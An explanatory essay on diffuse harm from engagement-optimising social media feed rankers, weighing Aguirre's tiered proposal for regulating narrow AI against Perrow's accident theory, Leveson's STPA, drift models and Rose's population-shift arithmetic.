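# Diffuse harm from engagement-driven recommender systems and other narrow AI

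## Recommender systems and the proposal to allow narrow AI

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user of a service. Online shops use recommender systems to suggest products, and music services use them to pick the next song, but the ones that have drawn the most criticism order the posts and videos in social media feeds, the lists that platforms show their users. A chronological feed puts the newest posts first. In an algorithmic feed, the order is set by a ranker, the part of the recommender system that scores and sorts the candidate items. Most large platforms now open on an algorithmic feed unless the user chooses otherwise.

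Platforms rank posts because far more are available than a user will look at. Someone who follows 400 accounts may have a thousand new posts waiting, and the platform could also offer millions from strangers, but that person will look at perhaps fifty in one sitting. The ranker chooses which ones to show. For each candidate, it estimates whether the user would click, comment or share the post with friends, and how many seconds of a video they would watch. It bases these estimates on what the user did with earlier posts and what other people with similar histories did. It then combines the estimates into a single score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The platform also records how the user responds to these posts and uses that data in later estimates.

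Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. It holds little information about whether people were glad they did these things. Someone who watches strangers argue for ten minutes and regrets it can leave much the same record as someone who happily watches a cooking video for ten minutes.

Most social platforms are free to use and sell advertising space, so they have a reason to rank posts for engagement. If an advertisement follows every fifth post, a user who scrolls through fifty posts sees ten advertisements, and one who scrolls through sixty sees twelve. Companies report that better ranking keeps users on the platform longer. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, credited improved recommendations with a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure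 spending surge*. If the density of advertisements stays constant, Meta has about 5% more advertising space to sell there. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) puts Meta's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $64.6 billion.

Companies optimise for engagement partly because of advertising, but also because engagement is easy to measure. The data arrive within seconds, for every user and every post, at almost no cost. To learn whether people were satisfied, a company has to ask them, and most people ignore surveys. Even a subscription service with no advertisements would find clicks and viewing time the easiest things to optimise.

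Published figures can't give an exact count of the people who use ranked feeds, but the total is in the billions even after generous allowance for duplicate accounts and people who only send messages. Meta's apps had an average of 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Veiga. That total includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which are mainly messaging services, so some of those people may never look at a feed. Meltwater's *Digital 2027 Report* (2026) gives 5.81 billion social media users across all platforms. In April 2026, the agency We Are Social put the number at 5.79 billion, or 69.9% of the world's population, but warned that it counts "user identities", which may not all be separate people. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, which uses the same kind of count, argues that it is a reliable guide to the number of real people. Facebook is generally the most used platform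 worldwide, followed by Instagram, according to Fagan's *Social Media Platform Use Around the World* (2026).

### Aguirre's three properties

Feed rankers are AI, but they seldom come up in arguments over whether to halt AI development. Those arguments mostly concern general-purpose systems, which can write code, give medical advice and plan a holiday. Several proposals would stop the most powerful of these and leave most narrow systems on the market. A narrow system is built for one kind of task. A chess program, for example, is narrow even though it beats every human player.

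One of the more detailed proposals is *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a long essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. Aguirre wants governments to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence and anything beyond it, and companies to build controllable tools instead. To define where the limit should be, he describes AI systems by three properties.

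Autonomy is independence of action. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots meet this definition, but GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, does not.

Generality means breadth of ability. A strongly general system can perform tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and learn new ones. GPT-4 is strongly general by this definition, but self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, are not.

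In this scheme, intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks, and the threshold is a human expert's performance on whatever the system does best. AlphaFold meets this threshold, but Aguirre places GPT-4 below it, which reflects both the fairly high bar and the date of his list, early 2025.

Aguirre objects to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Only humans have that combination at present, and he argues that it would let machines replace people wholesale and escape their control. If a system lacks one of the three properties, people keep some means of controlling it. A highly intelligent system with a narrow task has no competence outside its domain, and a highly intelligent general system that only answers questions still depends on a person to act on the answers. The essay's main policy proposals follow from this argument. Hard caps on computing power, initially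 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training and 10²⁰ per second for running a system, would block superintelligence. Below the caps, the regulatory burden on a developer would grow with the number of these properties in which a system is strong.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
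| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus specifications such as a permanent off-switch |
| RT-4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibition until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same prohibition |

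A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Legal liability would be graded in a similar way. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, making them responsible for harm even if they had not been careless. They would instead face ordinary fault-based liability if they showed that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it came with sufficient guarantees of safety and control. Aguirre gives the example of a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow. Existing road-safety regulation would still apply to it, but the enhanced liability would not.

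Aguirre says several times that narrow AI can be dangerous. Systems with two of the properties carry higher risk and "will require major efforts to manage". Tools can be dangerous too, and the essay gives the example of a chainsaw, which it compares with a pet tiger. In a footnote, Aguirre adds that some dangerous uses deserve a stricter tier regardless of how many of the properties a system has. For example, an expert system for virology should probably move up a tier even if it is narrow and passive.

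Aguirre also mentions newsfeed algorithms, as an example of the narrow AI that people already use without noticing. The essay treats attention capture and manipulation as a significant threat from the AI that would remain legal. It describes today's feed algorithms as addictive and predicts that AI-generated content, customised for one person's compulsive use, will succeed them. Aguirre writes that society's record in controlling all this "does not bode well". The essay proposes looser remedies than it does for general AI: laws on privacy, data rights and manipulation, and AI assistants with a duty of loyalty to their users. Overall, Aguirre thinks people can probably manage the permitted tools if they have the will to do so.

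### Where a feed ranker falls

A feed ranker scores low on generality because it can only order posts. It very likely scores high on intelligence within that task, since no human editor could estimate in under a second which of thousands of posts a stranger would watch to the end.

Whether recommender systems are autonomous is harder to settle. Engineers decide what the ranker should predict and how much each prediction should count, and the software then makes selections for billions of people without a human approving each one. In that respect it resembles the trading bot on Aguirre's list of strongly autonomous systems. But the essay also describes a system as passive if it mainly provides information and leaves the action to the user. A feed can be read that way too, since the ranker puts a video on the screen and a person decides whether to watch it. The definition of strong autonomy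 also requires many-step tasks or complex actions, and placing one post above another is neither.

If a ranker is strong in intelligence alone, it falls in tier RT-1, and its maker might not need to show anything before release. If its freedom from supervision counts as strong autonomy, it falls in RT-2, and the maker would need a safety case that bounds "the risk of major harm". In either case, the ranker's narrowness would give the maker a route to fault-based liability. The framework therefore has room for close scrutiny of feeds, but it doesn't settle what a safety case for a feed would have to measure, or whether a great many small or scattered injuries amount to a major harm.

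Aguirre's distinction between narrow and general AI raises a related difficulty. He describes narrow systems as having predictable scope and behaviour, though their results can be unpredictable. This is harmless in a chess program, where an unpredictable result is a surprising move, but the results of a feed include how its users feel and what they come to believe about their neighbours. Engineers can be certain that a ranker will only order posts and still have very little idea how a change in the order will affect readers.

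### Sorting narrow systems by failure

A government that restricts general AI but allows narrow AI would still have to decide which narrow systems need close supervision. A natural rule would be to judge each system by how bad the worst outcome in its domain could be and how far a failure could spread. Aguirre does not propose this rule, though the footnote on virology comes close to the first criterion. The second applies to narrow AI the theory of accidents that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed for nuclear plants and other hazardous technologies, in which much depends on how quickly trouble in one part of a system spreads to the rest.

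The rule gives sensible answers in easy cases. The virology system fails because its worst outcome is a pandemic. A trading bot can fail on spread, because a burst of mistaken orders moves prices and other firms' programs react before any human notices. A program that sorts holiday photographs passes both tests.

A feed looks more like the photograph sorter than the trading bot. If the ranker misjudges a user, the user sees a dull video and scrolls past it, while other people's feeds and systems such as power stations keep working. Even if the ranker broke down completely, most people would lose little more than an evening's entertainment, and the platform could show the newest posts first instead. Somebody could object that a feed's domain includes what a whole population reads about its politics, where the worst outcome is much worse than boredom. That is a fair objection to the first half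 of the rule, but it does not affect the second half, which still involves identifying a failure and tracing where it spreads.

Critics have blamed feeds for political hostility, damage to young people's mental health and ethnic violence in Myanmar. In each case, much of the accusation is that the ranker did its job by finding posts that people would react to and showing them. For the most part, then, the charges against feeds do not involve a local failure, in which a part or unit does not do what it was designed to do. The harm would instead be diffuse, meaning spread over many people or interactions, with no single event that accounts for it.

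None of this establishes that the critics are right. Veiga notes that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, but companies can settle simply to end a dispute, so the settlement proves little about causes. Whether a feed should pass depends on three questions that public argument tends to conflate: whether the harm is real, whether the ranking caused it or the same people would have been harmed with a chronological feed or no feed at all, and whether a safety criterion for narrow AI should count it. A person could answer yes to the first two and still answer no to the third, because they think consumer protection or child-safety law is better suited to address the harm. Aguirre leans somewhat toward this view, concentrating the gates on acute dangers and expecting the rules for "pervasive but less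 acute risks" to vary by jurisdiction.

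## What tests based on coupling and local failure look for

Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them, because small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw and the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, though they may be very rare.

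### Perrow's scheme

The theory divides a technology into four levels. *Book Review*, an undated account of the book for a university course, illustrates them with a nuclear plant. A part is a single item, such as a valve. A unit is a group of parts that does one job, such as a steam generator. Several units make up a subsystem, such as the secondary cooling. The whole plant is the system, which has perhaps one or two dozen subsystems.

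Perrow calls trouble an incident if it stays within a part or a unit, even if the operators have to shut the plant down. In an accident, the damage or disruption reaches a subsystem or the whole system. An accident must also be unintended, do more than trivial damage to people or objects, and affect how the system functions. At the time, the American nuclear industry filed roughly 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and Perrow estimated that 90% of them were incidents. Of the remaining 300 or so, he thought that 5 to 10%, or 15 to 30 a year, were "system accidents", in which several failures interact in an unanticipated way. The others were component failure accidents, in which one failure leads to the next along a path that engineers already knew about.

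Two properties make a system prone to system accidents. The first is complex interaction among its parts. Interactions are linear if people expect them or can at least see them happening, and complex if they are unfamiliar, hidden or hard to understand at the time. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia entry, contrasts an assembly line with a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. On the assembly line, a failure in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Perrow's signs of complexity include feedback loops, connections that several components share, instruments that give only indirect information, and limited understanding of the process.

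The other property is tight coupling. Coupling is how quickly and unavoidably a disturbance in one part of a system spreads to others. In a tightly coupled system, the process can't be delayed, the steps have a fixed order, only one method will reach the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. The only buffers and substitutes are those the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. Perrow's example is a university, which has complex interactions but can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a dean's mistaken decision. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so engineers may understand why one component failed and still be unable to save the rest.

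Perrow also sorted the potential victims of an accident into four classes. First-party victims are the operators and other workers on the site. Second-party victims are users, such as the passengers on a ship. Third-party victims are bystanders, and fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations. His policy advice considered all this along with the size of the possible disaster. He thought society should redesign, sharply cut back or abandon any complex, tightly coupled system that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate a large area.

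### A nuclear plant, an electricity grid and a feed

An assessor would apply the theory to other technologies by picking something that could fail, tracing where the disturbance spreads, and estimating whether people could stop it before it did serious damage.

The accident at Three Mile Island began when about a cup of water leaked from some seals and probably caused a false signal, which stopped two pumps in the secondary cooling system. Backup pumps started, but their valves had been closed since maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel kept giving off heat. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened correctly and then stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Coolant drained through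 it for 140 minutes. All four faults were present within the first thirteen seconds, according to *Book Review*. Following their training, the operators cut back the emergency water, and more than half of the core melted. Perrow notes that the staff could easily have handled any one of the failures alone.

An electricity grid can break down in a much simpler way. When one line fails, its load shifts to nearby lines. If those were already close to their limits, they overload and fail too, shifting the load again, as Wikipedia's *Cascading failure* describes. Engineers understand this sequence well, but it can happen faster than they can respond. A grid can therefore fail the test because of coupling alone, and the damage extends to hospitals, water pumps and everything else that needs power.

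For a feed, the part might be a statistical model that predicts whether a user will comment on a post. It belongs to a unit that combines several predictions into a score. The ranker is a subsystem of the platform, alongside others that sell advertising and remove banned posts. If the comment model breaks and gives every post the same estimate, the scores get worse, people see duller posts, some close the app early, and an engineer restores yesterday's version within hours. This failure shows few of Perrow's marks of tight coupling.

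| | Nuclear plant | Electricity grid | Feed ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the process wait? | No. Fuel needs cooling for days after shutdown | No. Supply must match demand from moment to moment | Yes. A post can appear an hour later |
| Can the steps change order? | Very little | Very little, especially when restarting after a blackout | Yes. Posts can appear in almost any order |
| Is there another method? | Only the backups that designers provided | Other lines, if they have spare capacity | Yes. The platform can show the newest posts first |
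| Is there slack? | Little | Reserves that operators plan in advance | Plenty. There are far more posts than anyone will read |

The ranker does much worse on complexity. It predicts from users' past behaviour, which depended partly on what earlier versions of the ranker showed them, so there is a feedback loop. Clicks are indirect information about what people value. Even the engineers have a limited understanding of why one post scores higher than another. On Perrow's chart, a ranker would probably sit near universities, which have complex interactions and loose coupling.

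One ranker also serves every user, so the same mistake can reach billions of people at once, which is a reason to doubt that its failures are local. In most cases, though, the result is only a dull feed. A fault that put dangerous medical advice at the top of every feed would be much more serious, and it would rightly count under the test.

The examples so far all begin with something going wrong. Now suppose that engineers release a new version of the ranker and users leave 3% more comments, because it finds more posts that start quarrels. The predictions are accurate, the scores are what the engineers intended, and the platform sells more advertising. Even if millions of people end up a little angrier with their neighbours, no part or unit has failed, and the system's output has increased without disruption. Under Perrow's definitions this is neither an accident nor an incident, though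 a faulty update that left the same users with blank screens for an afternoon would qualify much more easily.

### The argument in five premises

The case against relying on this kind of test can be written as five premises:

1. Tests based on coupling and local failure detect failures that spread.
2. A ranker that optimises for engagement can pass them.
3. Such rankers cause serious harm across a population.
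4. The harm comes from the optimisation, and not only from users or from media in general.
5. A criterion for permitting narrow AI should count harm of this kind.

If all five premises are true, a government can't rely on these tests alone to decide which narrow systems to permit. Premises 1 and 2 depend only on what the tests measure and how rankers work, so the theory of accidents is enough to assess them. Someone could accept both and still think feeds are harmless. Premises 3 and 4 need evidence about what feeds do to people, and premise 5 is a judgement about the purpose of a permit.

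Premise 1 describes Perrow's theory fairly. In it, both component failure accidents and system accidents begin when a part fails. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) observe in a footnote in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that he concentrated on failures, although components that work properly can also interact in unsafe ways. But the premise covers only one family of tests, and safety engineering also has two well-developed approaches for analysing harm that occurs without failure.

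### Starting from losses

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. Engineers traditionally tried to stop components from breaking, or to put barriers between one failure and the next. This works less well for software, which doesn't wear out. Leveson writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that software usually contributes to losses by doing exactly what its developers intended when that behaviour is unsafe.

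Her main example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed would not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The chemicals reacted and gave off gas. An automatic protection system then closed the outlet to the flare, a chimney for burning off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst, even though every physical safety device had worked as designed up to that point.

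Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives a less violent example that is closer to a feed. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the devices worked as designed and disabled the cars because the boats were moving. The cars couldn't drive off, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived, stranding many people who had never rented a car.

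Leveson and her colleagues developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems in advance. A system's stakeholders first list the losses they want to prevent. Analysts then diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. They look for control actions that could be unsafe, then work out scenarios in which those actions would occur, including ones where no component fails.

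For a feed, the list of losses could include teenagers' sleep. The diagram would show the ranker choosing videos, users reacting to them, and viewing time returning as feedback. Showing one more gripping video at two in the morning could be an unsafe control action. The scenario is easy to write, because the feedback records that the teenager kept watching but not that they were exhausted at school the next day. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) makes the general point that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

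This approach can include the harms that critics attribute to feeds. Leveson lists environmental pollution and damage to a company's reputation among the losses that analysts can study. The handbook's definition of a loss, reproduced in the Eclipse Foundation's documentation, ends with "any other loss that is unacceptable to the stakeholders". In an earlier tutorial, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, handbook co-author Thomas (2013) used a narrower definition, in which an accident is an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. No single event accounts for diffuse harm, so the handbook's wording fits it better.

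The weak point of the analysis is its list of losses. A platform that carried it out could list outages, data leaks and lost advertisers, and leave out political hostility. Nothing in the procedure would correct this unless a regulator or the affected people had a say in the list. A loss like political hostility is also hard to turn into a usable limit. Engineers can set a maximum pressure for a reactor, but nobody knows how much hostility between neighbours is too much, or how to measure how much of it one ranker causes. Finally, the analysis only identifies ways that harm could happen, so a plausible account of how a feed could harm teenagers still needs evidence that it does.

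### Drift towards danger

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, studied how organisations gradually become dangerous while everyone in them does ordinary work. In his account, people in a company can do their jobs in many different ways. Managers push them to cut costs, and they themselves look for ways to save effort. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the boundary of safe performance. Because well-designed systems have several layers of protection, someone can weaken one layer without any visible effect. Citing court reports on disasters including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Rasmussen concludes that they were caused by a systematic migration towards this boundary under competitive pressure, rather than by a coincidence of independent errors.

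In 2000, an Alaska Airlines jet crashed into the Pacific after a screw assembly that moved its horizontal tail failed. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* traces how the greasing interval for that screw grew. In the mid-1960s, the manufacturer recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the interval was 700 hours, and it then grew to 1,000, 1,200 and 1,600. In 1996 the airline switched to greasing it every eight months, or about 2,550 flight hours for its aircraft. Each extension was modest, and no one broke a rule. Mechanics measured wear on the screw much less often than they greased it, and nobody required them to record the results, though a record might have revealed the trend.

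Dekker attributes the drift to an imbalance in feedback. The airline could immediately measure the time and money it saved, but had no comparable measure of the safety it had given up. Each uneventful flight seemed to confirm that the last extension had been safe.

The development of a ranker could follow the same pattern. An engineer tests a small change, finds that viewing time rises by a fraction of a percent, and releases it. The next engineer starts from there. After several hundred such changes, the feed may be very different from the original, though nobody decided to make it so. Any harm to users is much harder to measure than viewing time and may appear years later. Drift explains how a company could arrive at a harmful product without malice or a single bad decision, though critics of social media often write as if there must have been one or the other.

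But the drift in these accounts leads to an accident. The long greasing intervals raised the risk of a crash, but they did passengers no harm until the screw failed. Critics of feeds usually mean that people are losing something all along, such as sleep or goodwill, and this could continue indefinitely without any equivalent of a crash. After a crash, investigators can work out where the safe boundary was. With a feed there may never be such an event, so the theory of drift describes the company's behavior better than it identifies the damage.

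Leveson's method and the accounts of drift do not refute premise 1, but they make it less important. A government that wanted to cover harm that occurs without a failure could keep the coupling test for reactors and trading bots and require a list of losses for feeds, without inventing a new kind of analysis.

### Whether a feed is tightly coupled to society

Premise 2, that an engagement ranker can pass, faces a more serious objection. The analysis above counted only the platform as the system, but feeds also connect people to one another, and a post can reach millions of them in minutes. When someone shares a false rumour and their friends react, the ranker can respond by showing it to more people, and a crowd may gather before anyone has checked it. If the system includes society, the feed looks tightly coupled.

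Rasmussen wrote in 1997 that information technology was increasing the coupling between systems, so that the effects of one decision could spread rapidly through global society. He cited the role of computerised trading in the Wall Street turbulence of 1987. Dulac and colleagues also explain tight coupling in terms of a change in one part that rapidly affects others. The change need not be a failure, so a popular rumour would count.

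A test based on coupling needs a limit on which social influences count. Newspapers, sermons, phone calls and school lessons all influence what people believe, and a program that sorts holiday photographs may bring up a picture that starts a family argument. If every social influence counts as coupling, the test no longer separates the dangerous systems from the rest. The concept was meant to make distinctions, even within one industry. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book by the American agency for research on healthcare quality, suggests that many healthcare organisations are complex in Perrow's sense but that only hospitals are tightly coupled. Tight coupling in this account means that a process must finish within a certain time once it has started, which is not true of the way people form opinions of their neighbours.

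Perrow became more cautious about treating society as one machine. Many people had feared that computers would fail together when the date changed to 2000, but widespread repairs prevented most of the trouble, and the remaining failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. He wrote that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems such as a plant or an aircraft, which may be only loosely coupled to other systems. He contrasted the engineer's picture of a grid with a web of overlapping relationships that offers many routes to the same goal. Most people who read a rumour in a feed phone a friend, check the news or ignore it.

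This reply does not answer a narrower version of the objection. A regulator could count a link as tight only if harm can spread through it faster than anyone can intervene. Newspapers and school lessons would pass, while a feed that can carry a call to violence across a city in an hour might fail. This criterion is workable, and it makes premise 2 weaker for sudden violence than for other harms. But because it measures the speed of sharing, it would apply equally to a messaging app with no ranker. It would also miss slower harms, such as a gradual rise in hostility or a decline in teenagers' mental health, because there would be years to intervene. For these harms, a ranker can pass even a test that includes its connections to society.

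### Slow harm and the fourth class of victim

Perrow's scheme seems to leave some room for slow harm, because its last class of victim consists of people who may not be born yet. Radiation or toxic chemicals from an accident can injure them decades later. Perrow was concerned with systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, but also with those able "to shorten or cripple the lives of thousands or millions more", as *Book Review* quotes him. In the encyclopedia entry, he wrote that risks to operators may be bearable, risks to users and bystanders less so, and risks to future generations least of all.

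By analogy, a feed's second-party victims would be its users, and its third-party victims would include people who have never opened the app but live with its political effects. Children who grow up in a more hostile society would be fourth-party victims. Anyone who shared Perrow's moral priorities would have reason to take such harm seriously if the evidence supported it.

Perrow's definitions still exclude it. The fourth class covers people who suffer late from an accident, so it applies only if there has been an accident. Perrow explicitly left out what he called "run-of-the-mill pollution", a plant's releases in normal operation. *Book Review* extends this exclusion to the greenhouse gases and toxic smoke from burning fossil fuels, on the grounds that their effects are diffuse and happen by design. The limit was reasonable for a book about accidents, and becomes a problem only if a government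 uses the theory to decide which technologies need no further scrutiny.

An undated essay, *Normal Accidents and Macro-Systems*, argues that complexity is the problem in both Chernobyl and global warming. Better decisions by the reactor's designers and operators could have prevented the explosion, but the operators of cars and power stations contribute to global warming whether or not they make mistakes. The essay calls global warming an unintended side effect. It adds that such society-wide systems are more loosely coupled than a reactor, but control over them is also much weaker because it involves so many people and agencies. If the critics are right about feeds, the harm is more like that of a coal-fired power station running normally than that of a reactor meltdown.

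## What makes a harm diffuse, and whether small harms add up

Smoke from a coal-fired power station causes diffuse harm. Thousands of people breathe in a little every day, and no investigator could identify when the damage happened. Diffuse harm takes three forms, which need different kinds of evidence, and public argument about feeds often switches between them.

### Three forms

Summed harm consists of small losses to very many people, such as those caused by leaded petrol. For much of the twentieth century, refiners added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines knocking, and cars spread the lead through the air and soil of cities. Lead damages developing brains. A typical child may have lost a few points of IQ, too few for a parent or teacher to notice, but the same thing happened to children all over the world.

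In rare severe harm, most people lose little or nothing and a small share are badly hurt. Doctors once hoped that clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol, would prevent heart disease. In a World Health Organization trial, almost everyone who took it came to no harm, but it seems to have killed more people than it saved, through complications that were fatal for about one patient in a thousand each year.

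Shared harm is damage to something people hold in common. Every course of antibiotics gives resistant bacteria a slight advantage. If doctors prescribe enough of them needlessly, infections become harder to treat, even in people who have never taken an antibiotic. A feed would cause shared harm if it damaged trust, or peace between groups, because people who don't use the feed would also be affected.

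One product can cause more than one form of harm. A feed might make most of its users sleep a little less and also push a few of them into an eating disorder, and a study designed to find the first effect could easily miss the second.

For summed harm, the average is the right measure, but the study has to be large. Suppose the true effect is 0.03 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the usual spread of a measure across people. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the conventional 5% significance level, researchers need about 17,400 people in each of two groups. A trial with 500 in each would probably find no significant effect, which would be very weak evidence that the effect didn't exist.

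An average can be badly misleading when harm is rare but severe, because a disaster for one user in a thousand barely changes the average. Researchers have to count the serious cases, or identify vulnerable users in advance and study them separately.

Shared harm is the hardest to study, because a comparison of users with non-users can miss it completely. If social media made a town angrier, residents who gave it up would still have the same angry neighbours as those who kept using it. Researchers have to compare whole towns or countries, which are few and differ in many other ways. Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, described a similar problem with any exposure that reaches everyone. If everybody smoked twenty cigarettes a day, he wrote, studies comparing patients with healthy people would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, since only people's susceptibility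 would differ.

### A small shift across a threshold

A small effect on a whole population can matter a great deal if serious harm begins at some threshold. Suppose a trait that puts people at risk, such as a tendency to low mood, is normally distributed, and harm begins 2 SD above the mean. About 2.28% of people are above that threshold. Then suppose a feed raises everyone's score by 0.03 SD, which would be less than half a point on an IQ scale, where one SD is 15 points. The threshold is now 1.97 SD above the new mean, and about 2.44% of people are above it. That is roughly 167,000 more people in every 100 million.

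The people who cross the line are those who started within 0.03 SD below it. The normal curve's height at 2 SD is about 0.054, so this strip holds roughly 0.03 × 0.054, or 0.16%, of the population. The exact figure is slightly higher because the curve rises towards the mean. The result depends heavily on where the line is. If harm began at 3 SD, the same shift would push only about 14,000 people in 100 million across it.

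The calculation assumes that the shift is causal. A survey could find a difference of 0.03 SD between heavy and light users only because people in low spirits spend more time on their phones. In that case, changing the feed would help nobody and the true number would be zero. If a third of the difference were causal, the number would be about 55,000.

The calculation also assumes that the shift lasts. People may feel worse for a month after a change to their feed and then get used to it, and the share above the line would then fall back to 2.28%. But if a second shift of 0.03 SD followed and neither faded, about 344,000 more people in 100 million would be above the line than at the start.

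The assumption that everyone moves by the same amount is probably the least realistic, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table shows what happens when the same average effect falls on different people.

| Who moves, and how far | Average shift | More people above the line, per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, up by 0.03 SD | 0.03 SD | 167,000 |
| A random 3% of people, up by 1 SD | 0.03 SD | About 408,000 |
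| 3% of people, all of whom start within 1 SD below the line, up by 1 SD | 0.03 SD | 3 million |
| 3% of people, all of whom start below the mean, up by 1 SD | 0.03 SD | None |
| A random half up by 0.5 SD, the other half down by 0.5 SD | Zero | About 1.4 million |

A trial that reported only the average effect would show the same result for the first four rows and no effect for the last. An average of 0.03 SD is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to millions of new cases.

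Even if all three assumptions hold, the figure of 167,000 may overstate the harm, because each of these people has moved by only 0.03 SD. Someone who goes from 1.98 to 2.01 SD on a depression scale feels almost the same as before. If the line is only a clinic's cutoff for a diagnosis, the "new cases" are mostly a new label for the same slight loss that everyone else suffered. The figure matters much more if the line marks an event such as a suicide attempt. Most risks probably fall between these two cases and rise gradually along the scale. A small shift then slightly raises many people's chances of a bad outcome, and some of them will suffer one who otherwise would not have.

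Counting only the people above a threshold can also understate the harm. *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention*, which applies Rose's ideas to psychiatry, reports an estimate from an American survey that as much as three-quarters of the social disability related to depression may occur in people who score too low to be counted as cases. Each has a mild problem, but there are a great many of them.

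Rose built his account of public health on this kind of reasoning. He distinguished why one person falls ill and another doesn't from why an illness is common in one population and rare in another. He pointed out that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. In figures he cited for Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had so many of the babies that they accounted for about half of all cases. Mothers aged 40 and over accounted for 13%, so a health service that screened only them would miss most cases.

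One consequence, which Rose called the prevention paradox, is that a policy can be brilliant for a population yet of only marginal use to any individual in it (Cambridge Public Health, *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*). The same might be true of a change to a ranker. Even if it spared 167,000 people in 100 million from serious harm, almost every user could truthfully say that it had done nothing for them.

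In a 1990 study, Rose and Day compared the mean level of several traits in different populations with the share of people who had abnormally high levels. The correlation was 0.97 for alcohol intake, 0.94 for body mass index, 0.85 for blood pressure and 0.78 for sodium intake. They concluded that such distributions move up and down as a whole. This is partly arithmetic, because if two distributions have the same shape, the one with the higher mean must have more people above any fixed threshold. The empirical finding is that the shapes were similar enough for this to hold. A uniform shift is therefore a reasonable first guess for drinking or blood pressure, but the study provides little evidence about feeds, which show different things to different people.

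### Cascades, structural risk and collapse

Several other ideas resemble diffuse harm, and some of them describe ways in which it can come about.

A cascade and a delayed accident both start with a single event. Investigators can trace a blackout, for example, to the line that failed first. A delayed accident may have victims as scattered as those of leaded petrol. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, notes that besides causing deaths and illnesses, the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak had slight and allegedly imperceptible effects on many people. But all the harm from Chernobyl came from one explosion, whereas stopping one car would not have prevented the harm from leaded petrol.

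The economist Alfred Kahn described another possibility in a 1966 essay on the "tyranny of small decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his example of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way to get there in all weathers. People took the car, bus or plane when they could, the line lost money, and it closed in May 1959, to the dismay of the commuters. Each had decided only how to travel that day. Nobody had asked them whether they wanted to keep the railway, and Kahn thought they might well have voted for it.

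Kahn's idea concerns how an outcome comes about, and the outcome itself may be concentrated, like the closure of one railway line. The idea partly applies to feeds. A user who taps on a post about a quarrel is deciding how to spend the next thirty seconds, but the ranker uses the tap as evidence of what to show them for months. The analogy fails for the company, because the railway had little choice but to stop running empty trains, whereas a platform chooses how much weight to give each tap.

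A more recent term, "essentially aggregative harms", comes from the political theorist Elizabeth Kahn (2023) and refers to social problems that result from many actions that nobody intentionally coordinates. Pollution from drivers burning leaded petrol fits this description. Harm from social media use fits it only partly, because a company decides which of the users' posts other users will see.

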